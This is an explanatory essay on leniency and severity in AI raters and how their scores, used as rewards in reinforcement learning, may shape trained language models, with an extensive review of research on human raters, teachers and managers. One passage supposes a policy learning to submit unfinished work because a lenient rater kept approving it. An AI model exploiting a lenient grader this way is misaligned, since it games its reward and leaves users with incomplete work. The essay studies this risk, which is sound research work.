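# Leniency and severity in AI raters, and their effect on the models trained on their scores

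## How a generous or harsh score can reach a trained model

Leniency and severity are a rater's systematic tendencies to score work higher or lower than a stated reference does. Psychologists and examiners have studied both in human raters for about a century, in school marking, staff appraisal and language tests. Language models now do a growing share of this scoring, and a language model that assigns scores or verdicts to work is called an AI rater. The work may be a student's essay or another language model's answer. Developers often use scores of such answers to train the model that wrote them, so any leniency or severity in the rater becomes part of what that model learns from.

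### Two raters and five essays

Suppose two raters mark the same five essays on a scale from 0 to 10. Rater A gives them 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, an average of 8. Rater B gives them 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, an average of 5. Rater B scores every essay three points lower than Rater A, but they agree on the ranking and on how far apart the essays are.

The harm from the disagreement depends on how the scores are used. If a teacher only wants to award a prize, there is no harm, since both raters pick the same winner. If the school reports the scores, students scored by Rater B look weaker than equally good students scored by Rater A. With a pass mark of 6, Rater A passes all five students and Rater B fails three.

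Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models score 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 points below. Yet all twelve models' scores had similar correlations with the human ones, between .47 and .56 (1 would be a perfect match in pattern), so a school that picked its rater by correlation would not see this difference in severity. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human scores but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite, an inexpensive and severe model.

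The third use of scores is training. A developer feeds the scores to a procedure that alters a language model so that it produces more of what scored well. If the scores were too generous or too harsh, any harm falls on the people who later use the model, rather than on a student. It is harder to tell whether there is any harm than with the pass mark, because a training procedure may depend on the order of the scores, their level, or both.

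### Severe compared with what?

The word "lenient" seems to go back to a 1929 paper by Kneeland, who used it for raters whose averages were well above the midpoint of the scale. Ford added "severe" for the low end two years later. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) recount this history in *Rating the Ratings*. They reviewed more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977 and found little agreement on what leniency meant. Some authors defined it as a higher rating than the person's behaviour warrants, and others as a consistent excess over an external criterion of true performance, a shift of the average away from the scale's midpoint, or simply an effect on the level of the ratings.

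Each of these has drawbacks. Nobody can observe true performance directly. The midpoint is easy to find, but using it assumes that average work belongs in the middle of the scale, and employers spend money on selection and training to raise work above that level. The choice of measure also changes results. In a study that Saal and colleagues summarise, police sergeants rated their subordinates on two kinds of form. One form did better on two common measures of leniency, and the other did better on a third, which measured how lopsided the scores were.

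A high average score can come from a generous rater or from good work, and the average alone isn't enough to determine which. In the example of the five essays, the midpoint rule classes Rater A, whose average is 8, as lenient by three points, and Rater B, whose average is 5, as neither lenient nor severe. But if the essays come from unusually good writers and a panel of experts also gives them an average of 8, Rater A has the level right and Rater B is severe.

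A claim about severity needs a reference, and the reference should be checked too. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, define severity as a fall in average scores that the quality of the performances does not explain. They also note that human ratings serve as the "gold standard" for automated scoring, although their subject is how human raters distort scores. If the human raters were lenient, an AI rater that scores at the right level will look harsh. The human scores in Sunkavalli's study came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who marked what. When Sunkavalli instead measured each model against the average of all the models, the ordering and the 219-point spread stayed the same and only the zero point moved. It is therefore safer to say that one rater is harsher than another than to say that either is too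 harsh. To show that a rater is too harsh, an investigator needs an anchor set, meaning work with trusted human scores, which can also be used to correct the rater.

### Faults that an average does not show

Raters can make other kinds of errors, some of which look like severity or are masked by it. The table adds three invented raters to the first two.

| Rater | Essay 1 (best) | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 (worst) | Average | Pattern |
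|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 | high level, clear separation |
| B | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | same separation, three points lower |
| C | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | range compression |
| D | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | central tendency |
| E | 7 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 8 | low discrimination |

Range compression means using too little of the scale, so that work of different quality gets similar or equal scores. Rater C has the same average as Rater A but gives three different essays an 8. Central tendency is the special case in which scores crowd around the midpoint, as Rater D's do. Textbooks often treated the two as the same. Saal and colleagues objected because scores can also bunch around a high or low average, where they harm decisions just as much. Jin and Eckes place the same raters on separate continua for severity, which lowers the average, and centrality, which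 shrinks the spread, so a rater can have either fault without the other.

Discrimination is how well a rater's scores separate better work from worse, whatever their average level. A wide spread of scores does not prove that a rater discriminates well. Rater E has the same average as Rater A and uses the scale as widely, but gives the top mark to the second-best essay and a 7 to the best, perhaps because Rater E is marking length rather than quality.

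A rater who gives an essay 9 on Monday and 6 on Tuesday may be inconsistent without being severe or lenient, and in that case the average of many readings would settle near a sensible score. Averaging does not remove severity. In Sunkavalli's study, nine of the twelve models reached the study's threshold for repeatable scores with a single reading and the other three needed two, but repetition made the scores more stable without making them more accurate. Lambert (2025) suggests a rule of thumb in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that human judgements about which answer is better tend to be noisy with little bias, while AI judgements tend to have little noise and more bias. If that is right, severity is a more typical problem for AI raters than erratic marking.

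Halo arises only when a rater gives several marks to one piece of work. A marker who admires an essay's argument may also raise its marks for grammar and structure, because a general impression has replaced separate judgements. Halo can raise or lower a particular student's scores while leaving the rater's overall average about right.

A rater's severity can also vary with the work being scored. For example, a rater might mark strong essays down three points and weak ones not at all. *Detecting and Measuring Rater Effects Using Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Myford and Wolfe, 2003) lists this differential severity as a separate effect from ordinary severity, central tendency, randomness and halo. The severity offset is the part of a rater's severity that is the same for every piece of work. Rater A and Rater B differ only in this offset, which makes them a simple example but probably an unusual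 pair.

### What an AI rater is

Most AI raters are ordinary language models given instructions for grading. The developer writes down the criteria, adds the work to be graded, and asks for a score or verdict, often with a short explanation. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt with instructions to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as accuracy and depth, and ignore length. Much of the appeal of AI raters is their low price. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, and an AI judgement under a cent.

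A prompted language model receives its criteria with each request, so the same model can rate both poems and computer code. The drawback of this flexibility, according to *JudgeStealer* (2026), is that the results can change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the responses and the randomness in how the model generates text. Developers also use reward models, which learn from examples of preferred and rejected answers to output a single number. A reward model usually gives no explanation, and its criteria come from its training data. Developers therefore give instructions such as "be strict" mainly to prompted language models.

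In pointwise rating, the AI rater scores one response by itself. In pairwise rating, it chooses the better of two responses, and ties are sometimes allowed. Rater A and Rater B would make the same choice on every pair of essays, so the offset between their pointwise scores would not show in their pairwise choices. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that AI raters' pointwise scores shifted considerably with the language of the text, while their accuracy on pairs stayed high. One rater got 93.0% of pairs of chat answers right in English, 91.0% in Russian and 93.6% in Italian. However, this measure counts a pair as right when the better answer scores at least as high as the worse one, so a rater that gave every answer an 8 would get 100%.

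Many AI raters return only a pass or a fail. A lenient rater of this kind tends to pass work that fails the intended standard (false acceptance), and a severe one tends to fail work that meets it (false rejection). *OSReward* (2026) tested AI raters on whether a program operating a computer had completed its task. Most were lenient and approved nearly everything, including failures. A smaller, stricter group caught more failures but also rejected more real successes. False acceptances made up two-thirds of all errors and at least 48% of each rater's errors. Two raters with equal accuracy can err in opposite directions, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a rater is lenient or severe.

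### From a score to a trained model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward. Lambert explains it with a thermostat that must hold a room at 70°F by turning a heater on or off. The thermostat earns one point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random. Over many attempts, training makes the actions that earned points more likely, until the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The rule that picks an action in each situation is the policy, and the number that training is meant to increase is the reward.

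When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, a rule for producing responses to prompts. An action is usually a whole response, and the reward is a number for that response. No instrument measures whether an essay is persuasive or advice is sound, so developers use an AI rater. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) gives an example in which a fixed language model, Qwen3-14B, reads the prompt, the response and a reference answer, then scores the response from 1 to 10. The developers rescale the score to run from 0 to 1 and use it as the reward, so any generosity in Qwen3-14B's scoring carries over into the reward.

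That experiment uses group-relative training, whose best-known form is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, four in this case, and the rater scores each one. Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, so the effect of a score depends on the other scores in the group. The standard version also adjusts for how widely the group's scores vary.

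The path from a rater's severity to a model's behaviour has four steps:

1. The rater and its instructions. A developer chooses an AI rater, writes the criteria, and may add an instruction to be harsh or encouraging.
2. The distribution of scores. Over many responses the scores have an average, a spread and an order, and a change of instruction could disturb any of them.
3. The conversion of scores into a training signal. The developer can use the score directly as a reward, compare it with the group's average, keep only responses above a cut-off, or turn the scores into pairs of better and worse responses.
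4. The behaviour learned. The policy changes, and its new responses may or may not be better by the standard the developer had in mind.

The third step can determine whether a difference in leniency changes the training data. A cut-off of 6 would keep all five essays as examples to imitate under Rater A's scores and two under Rater B's, but pairs built from either set of scores would be the same. When checking the fourth step, researchers cannot rely on the training rater, whose scores the policy learns from, to judge whether training went well, because a rater that was lenient during training will probably be lenient about the finished model too. They therefore use a reference rater, a separate and usually stronger rater used only to check the result.

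The rest of the subject raises two questions. The first is how much an instruction to be harsh or generous shifts an AI rater's scores, and whether it changes their spread and order as well as their level. The second is whether a policy trained on the shifted scores learns a distorted standard of quality, such as submitting unfinished work because a lenient rater kept approving it, or whether the shift disappears before it affects the policy.

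## Why human raters are lenient or severe, and what happened when they were told to change

Long before AI raters existed, psychologists told human raters to be less generous and measured the effect. Knowing why raters are lenient helps explain the results, because much leniency is deliberate and some of it may not be an error.

### From "metallics" to rating scales

In 1913 the physician William Osler divided medical examiners into "metallics", whose hard faces unnerved candidates, and "molluscoids", who couldn't bring themselves to fail anyone. He thought most examiners were sensible people in between. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, trace the complaint back to an 1872 poem about "the Vulture" and "the Husbandman". Medical schools now call severe examiners hawks and lenient ones doves.

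Psychologists met the same problem in rating forms for soldiers and employees. Rugg studied US Army ratings in the early 1920s and concluded that one rater's estimate was inadequate and that several should be averaged. In 1922 Kingsbury described three faults that researchers still look for: halo, a habit of rating high or low, and a fear of making distinctions. Kingsbury did not try to quantify these faults, but later researchers did. By the 1970s, according to Saal and colleagues, by far the most popular measure of leniency was the distance between a rater's average and the midpoint of the scale. This measure caused trouble in rater training, because a rater's average can move towards the midpoint without the ratings becoming more accurate.

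### Reasons to be generous

A manager who rates an employee usually has to go on working with that person, and a low score can lead to an awkward conversation and lose the employee a pay rise. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) lists other motives from earlier research: managers inflate scores to encourage a poor performer, reward people they like or win loyalty, and sometimes they mark down a rebellious subordinate who has done good work. Managers can do all of this while judging the work accurately, and some of the researchers cited in the paper argue that managers recognise poor performance well enough but don't report it.

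If that is right, ratings should rise when decisions depend on them. Taylor and Wherry predicted this in 1951, but about half of the later studies did not support the prediction. Jawahar and Williams pooled 22 studies, with a combined sample of 57,775, in which researchers varied the purpose of the ratings. Some raters believed the scores would affect pay, promotion or retention, and others believed they were for research or staff development. This design largely avoids the problem that a high average may simply reflect good work.

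Ratings given for pay or promotion averaged .25 standard deviations higher than ratings given for research (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread). After a correction for the unreliability of ratings, the difference was .32. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of .32 puts the typical rating for pay or promotion above about 63% of those for research. Jawahar and Williams counted every study equally because three studies supplied 92% of the sample. When they weighted the studies by size, the uncorrected difference was .40.

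The effect was much larger in some conditions than in others:

| Condition | Corrected difference | Compared with | Corrected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real workplaces | .41 | Laboratories | .09 |
| Raters from organisations | .50 | Student raters | .22 |
| Rating a subordinate | .40 | Rating a superior | .09 |
| Watching people in person | .41 | Watching videotapes | −.04 |

Several of these groups are small, with only six laboratory studies and two that used videotapes. The effect also varied so much between studies that in some settings the purpose probably made no difference or even reduced leniency. Still, leniency grows when real managers rate real subordinates and the scores count, which fits the explanation.

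Most of the experiments on telling raters to change used students who rated strangers on videotape. Unlike managers, these students did not have to work with the people they rated, so the experiments are a weak guide to managers. They may be a better guide to AI raters, which have no working relationships to protect either.

### Hawks and doves

Raters who face the same incentives still differ in leniency, so incentives cannot be the whole explanation. Kane, Bernardin and colleagues (1995), in *Stability of Rater Leniency*, followed raters in three real appraisal settings and found that leniency was a relatively stable tendency of the individual, as the psychologist J. P. Guilford had supposed in 1954. In *Rater leniency and performance appraisal discomfort*, 178 business students rated the other members of their groups on three projects. Their leniency was also stable, and their answers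 to a questionnaire about how uncomfortable they found appraising people predicted it. Temperament and incentives are therefore not fully separate causes, because some people are more strongly motivated than others to avoid an awkward conversation.

McManus and colleagues measured how much examiners differ in severity, using 2001 to 2004 data from PACES, a high-stakes practical examination that UK doctors take on the way to becoming specialist physicians. Two examiners watch each candidate carry out the same task with the same patient and mark it without conferring, so differences between candidates cannot explain why one examiner regularly marks lower than the other. Examiners change partners between sittings, which allowed the researchers to link the pairs and place all 1,259 examiners on a single scale of severity, using a statistical method called the many-facet Rasch model.

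Differences between candidates accounted for 87% of the systematic variation in marks, differences between examiners for 12%, and differences between tasks for 1%. Examiners' severity followed roughly a bell curve, with "hawks" at one end, "doves" at the other, and most examiners in between. At the extremes, the differences between examiners were about as large as the gap between a Fail and a Pass on a single task.

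Differences in examiners' severity had a surprisingly small effect on who passed. When McManus and colleagues adjusted the marks for severity, 95.9% of the 10,145 results stayed the same. Another 2.6% of candidates would have passed instead of failing, and 1.5% would have failed instead of passing. The overall pass rate would have risen from 46.6% to 47.6%. The main reason, according to the follow-up study *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners*, is that each candidate met ten examiners, so no single severe or lenient examiner had much influence.

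A severe examiner can do more damage when there are fewer examiners. In an earlier version of the examination, analysed in 1974, two examiners agreed a mark for each candidate. Of the candidates who met one particular examiner, 46.3% passed, compared with 66.0% of the rest. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a more extreme case from 2008, in which examiners' severity accounted for 44% of the variation in scores on a communication skills test and students' ability for only 10.3%. If a developer uses one AI rater for every score, there are no other raters to offset its severity.

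Severe examiners in PACES also tended to stay severe. McManus and colleagues estimated severity separately for an earlier and a later period, with different candidates and different pairings of examiners. For the 749 examiners who took part in both periods, the two estimates correlated at .46. The correlation rose to .60 among those who had marked at least 200 candidates, whose severity could be estimated more precisely.

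It is less clear why some examiners are harsher. Age and sex made no reliable difference. More experienced examiners and those from ethnic minorities were slightly more severe, but McManus and colleagues had no explanation for either result. They mention a suggestion that some examiners are "candidate centred" and want to pass as many people as possible, while others are "patient centred" and want to protect patients from incompetent doctors. On this view, hawks and doves may see the same performance but disagree about whether a false acceptance or a false rejection is worse, and closer attention to the candidate would not settle that disagreement.

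McManus and colleagues advise against telling severe examiners that they are severe and letting them adjust. A bias that stays the same can be subtracted from the marks afterwards, but the bias of an examiner who is trying to compensate, and may overdo it, keeps changing. They would rather leave examiners alone and pair a severe one with a lenient one. They did not test what happens when examiners try to correct themselves, but psychologists studying staff appraisal had already run similar experiments.

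### Telling raters to avoid leniency

The standard method was rater error training. In a version from 1948, the trainer defined halo and leniency, discussed them with the group and told everyone to avoid them. By the 1970s there were three-day workshops with videotapes, practice and feedback. Stamoulis (1990) reviews these studies in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*. Many of them succeeded by their own measures, with raters showing less leniency and halo after training, in one case for six months.

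Those measures described the scores but did not show whether the scores were right. Bernardin, a leading researcher in the field, conceded in 1978 that psychologists could "only assume" that ratings with less measured error were more valid. To check the assumption, they needed performances with a credible correct score. One solution was to film actors. For *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), Borman used five- to nine-minute tapes of actors doing two jobs, with scripts that set how well they performed each aspect of the work. Experts then supplied reference scores. Stamoulis reports that error training did not make the trainees' ratings more accurate, and a similar 1975 study by Borman had the same result.

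The closest human precedent for telling an AI rater to be harsher is an experiment that Bernardin and Pence published in 1980. They suspected that error training mostly taught people what a set of ratings ought to look like. Their raters were undergraduates, and they measured accuracy as the average distance between a student's ratings and target scores from a separate group. Stamoulis reports that students who received error training gave lower ratings on average, and that their ratings of different qualities in the same person moved together less. Both changes were aims of the training, but these students' ratings were also further from the target scores than those of students with no training.

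Bernardin and Pence attributed this to a new response set, a habit of answering in a certain pattern whatever the material. If a trainer warns that most people rate too high, raters can most easily comply by rating lower. Bernardin and Buckley added in 1981 that such training makes its purpose obvious, so participants may also have been giving the experimenters what they seemed to want. Telling an AI rater to "be strict" has a similar weakness, because it gives a direction without indicating the right score.

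One experiment with students is limited evidence, and later results were mixed. Hedge and Kavanagh (1988) trained university supervisors and also found that error training reduced accuracy. They measured accuracy by correlation, which ignores the overall level of the scores, so it was the pattern of the ratings that became less accurate. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, a programme aimed at accuracy, both or neither. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy. The evidence that error training fails to improve accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces it.

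### Why a lower score can be a worse one

An instruction can reduce both accuracy and leniency as researchers usually measured it. In an invented example, a manager rates five employees on a scale from 0 to 10, is told to stop being so generous, and rates them again.

| Employee | Expert panel | Manager, before | Manager, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
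| 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 7 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| Average distance from the panel | | 0.6 | 1.4 |

If the midpoint is the standard, the manager has improved a great deal, from 2.6 points too lenient to 0.6. But compared with the panel, the manager was only slightly generous to begin with and is now much too harsh. The manager also took two or three points from good employees and only one from the weakest, so the scores now separate good work from bad less clearly. Employee 2, who used to score a point above employees 3 and 4, is now tied with them.

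The instruction could have helped if the manager had been too generous. If the panel's scores had been 7, 7, 6, 6 and 2, cutting two points from each of the manager's first ratings would have made them all correct. Whether "be harsher" is good advice depends on how far off the rater was initially and whether the rater can lower every score by the same amount.

Bernardin and Pence doubted that raters were as far off as the midpoint measure implied. Employers hire selectively and bad workers tend to leave, they argued, so most of those who remain may deserve high ratings. A similar argument applies to halo, because people who are good at one part of a job are often good at others. A rater who has learned to spread out a person's marks across those parts may be hiding a real correlation.

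The broadest check on the old assumption is *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989), a meta-analysis of ten studies with 1,096 participants. It compared measures of halo, leniency and range restriction (range compression, in the terms used here) with measures of accuracy. The average correlation was .05, so knowing how lenient a set of ratings looked would have told someone almost nothing about how accurate it was. Even at the 90th percentile, after statistical corrections, the correlation was only .11.

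Part of the difficulty is that "accuracy" covers several things. Cronbach divided it into four components in 1955, and they help to pin down what an instruction might repair or break:

- Elevation concerns whether the rater's overall average is right.
- Differential elevation concerns whether each person's average is right relative to other people's.
- Stereotype accuracy concerns whether the average for each quality, such as punctuality, is right relative to the other qualities.
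- Differential accuracy concerns whether the rater has caught each person's particular strengths and weaknesses.

Stamoulis expected error training to improve elevation, reasoning that most raters start out too lenient, but to do little for the other three components. A general push towards lower scores has no obvious way of improving those three, because it gives raters no information about who did what well.

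### Teaching a standard instead

In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed an alternative they called frame-of-reference training. Trainees first discuss what the job requires. They then read short descriptions of three employees, one outstanding, one average and one unsatisfactory, and rate each employee, giving reasons. The trainer gives the correct ratings, explains which behaviour justifies them, and discusses any disagreements. Lenient and severe trainees both learn that a particular performance deserves, for example, a 5.

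Pulakos's accuracy programme similarly directed raters' attention to the behaviour they would judge and the scale they would use. It made ratings more accurate and less lenient, although it did not target leniency. Raters who also received error training were less accurate than those who had only the accuracy programme, which suggests that the warnings about errors interfered with the accuracy training.

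*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combined the early studies in a meta-analysis of four kinds of rater training. It found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by .83 of a standard deviation, which is large for a training course. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of more than four times as many studies, confirmed that the method works but found that it improves some measures of accuracy more than others. Its estimate was .50, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019).

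Even the smaller estimate may be somewhat too high. Stamoulis points out that in several early experiments the frame-of-reference groups had longer sessions, or practice and feedback that the other groups lacked. Bernardin and Pence had tried an early version without practice or feedback, and it did better than error training but no better than no training. Stamoulis therefore ran an experiment that kept the format of the two kinds of training as similar as possible. Frame-of-reference training still improved the three components of accuracy other than elevation. However, "accurate" in these studies means close to the experts' scores, and the training consists largely of showing people how experts score, so if the experts are too lenient, the trainees will learn to be too lenient as well.

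Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested several kinds of training on 85 students and 42 employees. Error training increased participants' knowledge of rating biases but did not bring their ratings closer to the experts'. The group that received all the kinds of training combined came closest to the experts when rating how well an employee did the core tasks. This seems to conflict with Pulakos's finding that error training spoiled the benefit of accuracy training. However, the student groups had only 15 to 19 members each, and the combined programme covered more material than the others, so the comparison doesn't show that the error training contributed anything.

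Frame-of-reference training also does little for a manager who knows the right score and enters a higher one, and it has not eliminated differences in severity between clinical examiners. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies of examiner training, most of which used frame-of-reference methods when they tried to align examiners' standards. Some reported modest gains in consistency or accuracy, while others found almost no change or found only that examiners had become more severe. In a 1980 study, 18 examiners scored videotaped examinations twice, two months apart, and even those who had received extensive training did not agree with one another significantly better. In a 2008 study, examiners who had attended a half-day course gave lower marks than those who had not, but this difference alone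 cannot show which group was nearer the right standard. Where training did help, the benefit seemed clearest for borderline performances, where a small change in severity is most likely to turn a pass into a fail.

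## How strict or lenient grading changes the people who are graded

A strict or lenient grade can change what a person does next. A student with a strict teacher might study harder or give up, and an employee with a generous manager might relax or feel encouraged. Economists have looked for these effects by following students and employees after they received strict or lenient ratings.

Theory alone doesn't settle whether stricter grading makes students learn more. If a teacher raises the pass mark from 50 to 60, a student who was heading for 55 has a reason to study more, but one who could only just reach 50 may decide that 60 is impossible and stop trying. In economic models from the 1990s, too, a higher standard makes some students learn more and others less, according to *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026).

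### Strict teachers and test scores

In *Do High Grading Standards Affect Student Performance?*, Figlio and Lucas (2000) used records from Alachua County, Florida, where children took both a state and a national standardised test. They measured each teacher's strictness by comparing the teacher's grades with the children's state test results, to tell strict teachers from those with weak students. They measured learning with the national test. The records covered almost every third, fourth and fifth grader between 1995 and 1999, about 1,800 per grade each year.

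Most teachers graded generously. *The Gentleman's A*, Figlio and Lucas's account of the study in Education Next, reports that only 9% of the children who got an A from their teacher reached the top level of the state test, which the state had designed to correspond to an A. Teachers' strictness was also fairly stable, as it was among the medical examiners in PACES. A year later, 75% of the most lenient third of teachers were still in that third.

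Figlio and Lucas found that children learned more with teachers who graded strictly. One standard deviation of extra strictness was associated with about a fifth of a year's extra progress. The study compared the same children under different teachers, and most children were almost as likely to move to a teacher with different standards as to one with similar standards. The result is therefore unlikely to reflect only schools giving their faster learners to strict teachers.

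Strict grading made no detectable difference to the weakest children, those more than about 0.8 standard deviations below average in reading or 0.9 in maths. Strong children gained most from it in weak classes, and weaker children in strong ones. Figlio and Lucas find this intuitive because a strong child in a weak class can usually count on a high grade, while a weak child in a strong class risks a low one. In both cases a strict teacher gives the child more reason to work.

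*Making the Grade* (Gershenson, Holt and Tyner, 2022) found a similar pattern among older students. It used records for 365,004 students who took Algebra I in North Carolina between 2006 and 2016, and compared students in the same school, grade and year who had different teachers. Students whose teacher was one standard deviation stricter than average scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on the state's algebra test. Part of the gain lasted into later maths courses. Students of the strictest quarter of teachers later scored 0.07 standard deviations higher in Algebra II, and 0.04 higher in Geometry, than students of the most lenient quarter.

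Gershenson and colleagues also checked whether strict grading made students disengage, and found slightly fewer unexcused absences under stricter grading. When they split the sample into 20 groups by race, sex, ability and type of school, every group gained from strictness. Earlier studies had found larger differences between groups. Betts and Grogger (2003), who compared standards between schools, found that high-ability and white students benefited most, and Bonesrønning (2004), who studied Norway, found large effects for high achievers and small ones for low achievers. The findings differ on how much weaker students gain, but in all these studies strict grading raised test scores on average.

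### Separating strict teachers from good ones

Denning and colleagues object to how the earlier studies measured strictness. Those studies count a teacher as strict if the teacher's students score higher on the test than other students with the same grade. But a teacher who is good at teaching could also produce high test scores for a given grade. When they rebuilt the measures with data from Los Angeles, the measures had a correlation of .76 with teachers' general ability to raise test scores.

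Gershenson and colleagues left each year's students out of the calculation of their own teacher's strictness. This stops one unusually good class from driving the result, but it doesn't rule out that strict teachers are just better teachers, since a good teacher is good in other years too. Figlio and Lucas addressed this possibility by asking parents to grade their children's teachers. Parents were 50% more likely to give a B or below to a strict teacher than to a lenient one, which suggests they didn't see strict teachers as better.

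To separate the two, Denning and colleagues predicted each student's grade from test scores, earlier grades, attendance and similar information, and measured a teacher's generosity by how much higher their grades consistently were than predicted. They then compared teachers who differed in generosity but were equally good at raising test scores and at improving outcomes such as attendance. Their data covered 868,217 high-school students in Los Angeles from 2004 to 2013, and students in Maryland from 2013 to 2023, whom they could follow into college and work.

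They also separated two kinds of generosity, giving higher grades on average and being especially reluctant to fail anyone. The table shows the estimated effect of one year with maths and English teachers who are one standard deviation more generous in each way.

| Outcome | Higher grades on average | More passes |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores a year later, Los Angeles | −0.024 standard deviations in maths, −0.021 in English | no effect |
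| Finishing high school within five years | −0.8 percentage points in Los Angeles, −0.1 in Maryland | +0.5 in Los Angeles, +0.2 in Maryland |
| Enrolled in college a year after high school, Maryland | −0.6 percentage points | no effect |
| Yearly earnings in the six years after high school, Maryland | −$56 to −$145 | small gain in the first three years |

The loss in test scores is small, about a fifth of the effect of a similar difference in teaching ability in maths. It was about the same for students with above-average and below-average records, although college enrolment fell more among the weaker students. Denning and colleagues estimate that a year of teaching by one such generous grader reduces students' combined lifetime earnings by $213,872, or roughly $2,300 for each of about 92 students. The estimate assumes that the loss in the first six years continues at the same rate.

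Extra passes mainly helped weaker students. They reduced the chance of having to repeat a year by 1.2 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.4 in Maryland, about a tenth of the usual rate. Part of this benefit comes from graduation rules rather than learning, since a student who fails a required course must make up the credit to graduate. Later, more students enrolled in two-year colleges, but fewer started or completed four-year degrees.

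The contrast between the two kinds of generosity is somewhat uncertain because they had a correlation of .86 in Los Angeles. Few teachers there were generous in one way but not the other, and estimates of the separate effects depend heavily on those few. In Maryland the correlation was only about .36, and the results for graduation went in the same directions as in Los Angeles, which makes the contrast more believable.

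Two other studies that Denning and colleagues cite avoid some of the difficulty of telling strict teachers from good ones. One used the US Naval Academy, which assigns students to instructors at random. Students whose instructors gave higher grades tended to do worse in follow-on courses. The other, by Bowden, Rodriguez and Weingarten, used a 2014 statewide change to North Carolina's high-school grading scale, a change that FutureEd's *Easing Academic Standards Hurts Struggling Students* also describes. More lenient grades reduced attendance and college-entrance test scores for some students. The scale changed for everyone at once, so the result does not depend on working out which teachers are strict.

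### Generous managers

Evidence from the workplace is less favourable to strictness. *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases* (Bol, 2011) found that lenient ratings were associated with better performance later, while centrality, or bunching scores around the middle, reduced improvement.

Bol studied a Dutch financial firm that had introduced a new bonus scheme in 2003. The study used records from five branches for 2003 and 2004, as van der Beek (2012) explains in *Empirie voor een theoretisch model over de effecten van functioneringsgesprekken*, a thesis on appraisal interviews. Managers rated employees on objective and subjective measures. Bol tested for leniency by checking whether the subjective scores were higher than the objective ones after allowing for other differences, and for centrality by checking whether scores were too close together.

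Bol suggests that employees see a generous rating as fairer and work harder in return. Giving similar scores to unequal work has the opposite effect because it weakens the link between effort and pay, according to *why do performance evaluations become biased*, a summary of Bol's research. In the firm Bol studied, the harm came from these similar scores rather than from generous ones.

But this is one firm over two years, and no one assigned employees to lenient managers at random. Managers were more lenient towards people they had strong relationships with, and a good relationship may itself improve someone's work. They were also more lenient towards weak performers, and people who have had a bad year often do better the next year anyway. CIRANO's *Supervisors and performance systems* suggests that supervisors who give high ratings whatever the quality of the team they take over may be kind,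 or may be better managers whose teams improve.

### Fixed shares of high and low ratings

An employer can prevent bunching by requiring managers to give each rating to a fixed share of employees, a system known as a forced distribution. General Electric's version put 20% of employees in the top group, 70% in the middle and 10% at the bottom (Loberg, Nüesch and Foege, *Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration*, 2021).

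Requiring managers to give a fixed number of each rating removes average leniency. If a manager with ten employees must give two 5s, seven 3s and one 1, the average is always 3.2, and a manager who wants to be generous to one person has to be less generous to another. The average therefore gives no information about the team. If all ten employees improve equally, their ratings stay the same, and a competent person on an excellent team can get a 1 while a weaker person on another team gets a higher rating. Group-relative training, which also compares within a set, has a similar limitation.

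Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2013), in *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, ran a laboratory experiment in which participants did real tasks and supervisors' ratings determined their bonuses. Some supervisors could rate as they liked, while others had to follow a forced distribution, which required them to give a range of grades. Workers were about 6% to 12% more productive under the forced distribution, though the benefit was less clear among participants who had first experienced free ratings.

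The experiment doesn't show that leniency had held the workers back, because a forced distribution changes both the average rating and the spread. There is some reason to think the spread mattered. Even when supervisors could rate freely, deliberately differentiating between workers led to more output in later rounds. This fits Bol's finding that bunched scores do more harm than generous ones.

A forced distribution also gives colleagues a reason to compete. When Berger and colleagues gave workers a simple way to sabotage each other, the system did more harm than good. Loberg and colleagues had people put cards in order, alone or in teams, and found that a forced distribution made individuals faster and teams slower. Some companies instead ask a committee to review managers' ratings. That can produce the distribution senior management wants without making individual ratings more accurate,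 because influential supervisors are better at protecting the ratings they gave.

### Effort, information and fairness

The ratings in these studies may have changed people's behaviour by affecting how hard they tried, by teaching them what counts as good work, or by seeming fair or unfair. Some of these effects have no counterpart in a model being trained, so the human evidence can only suggest hypotheses about models.

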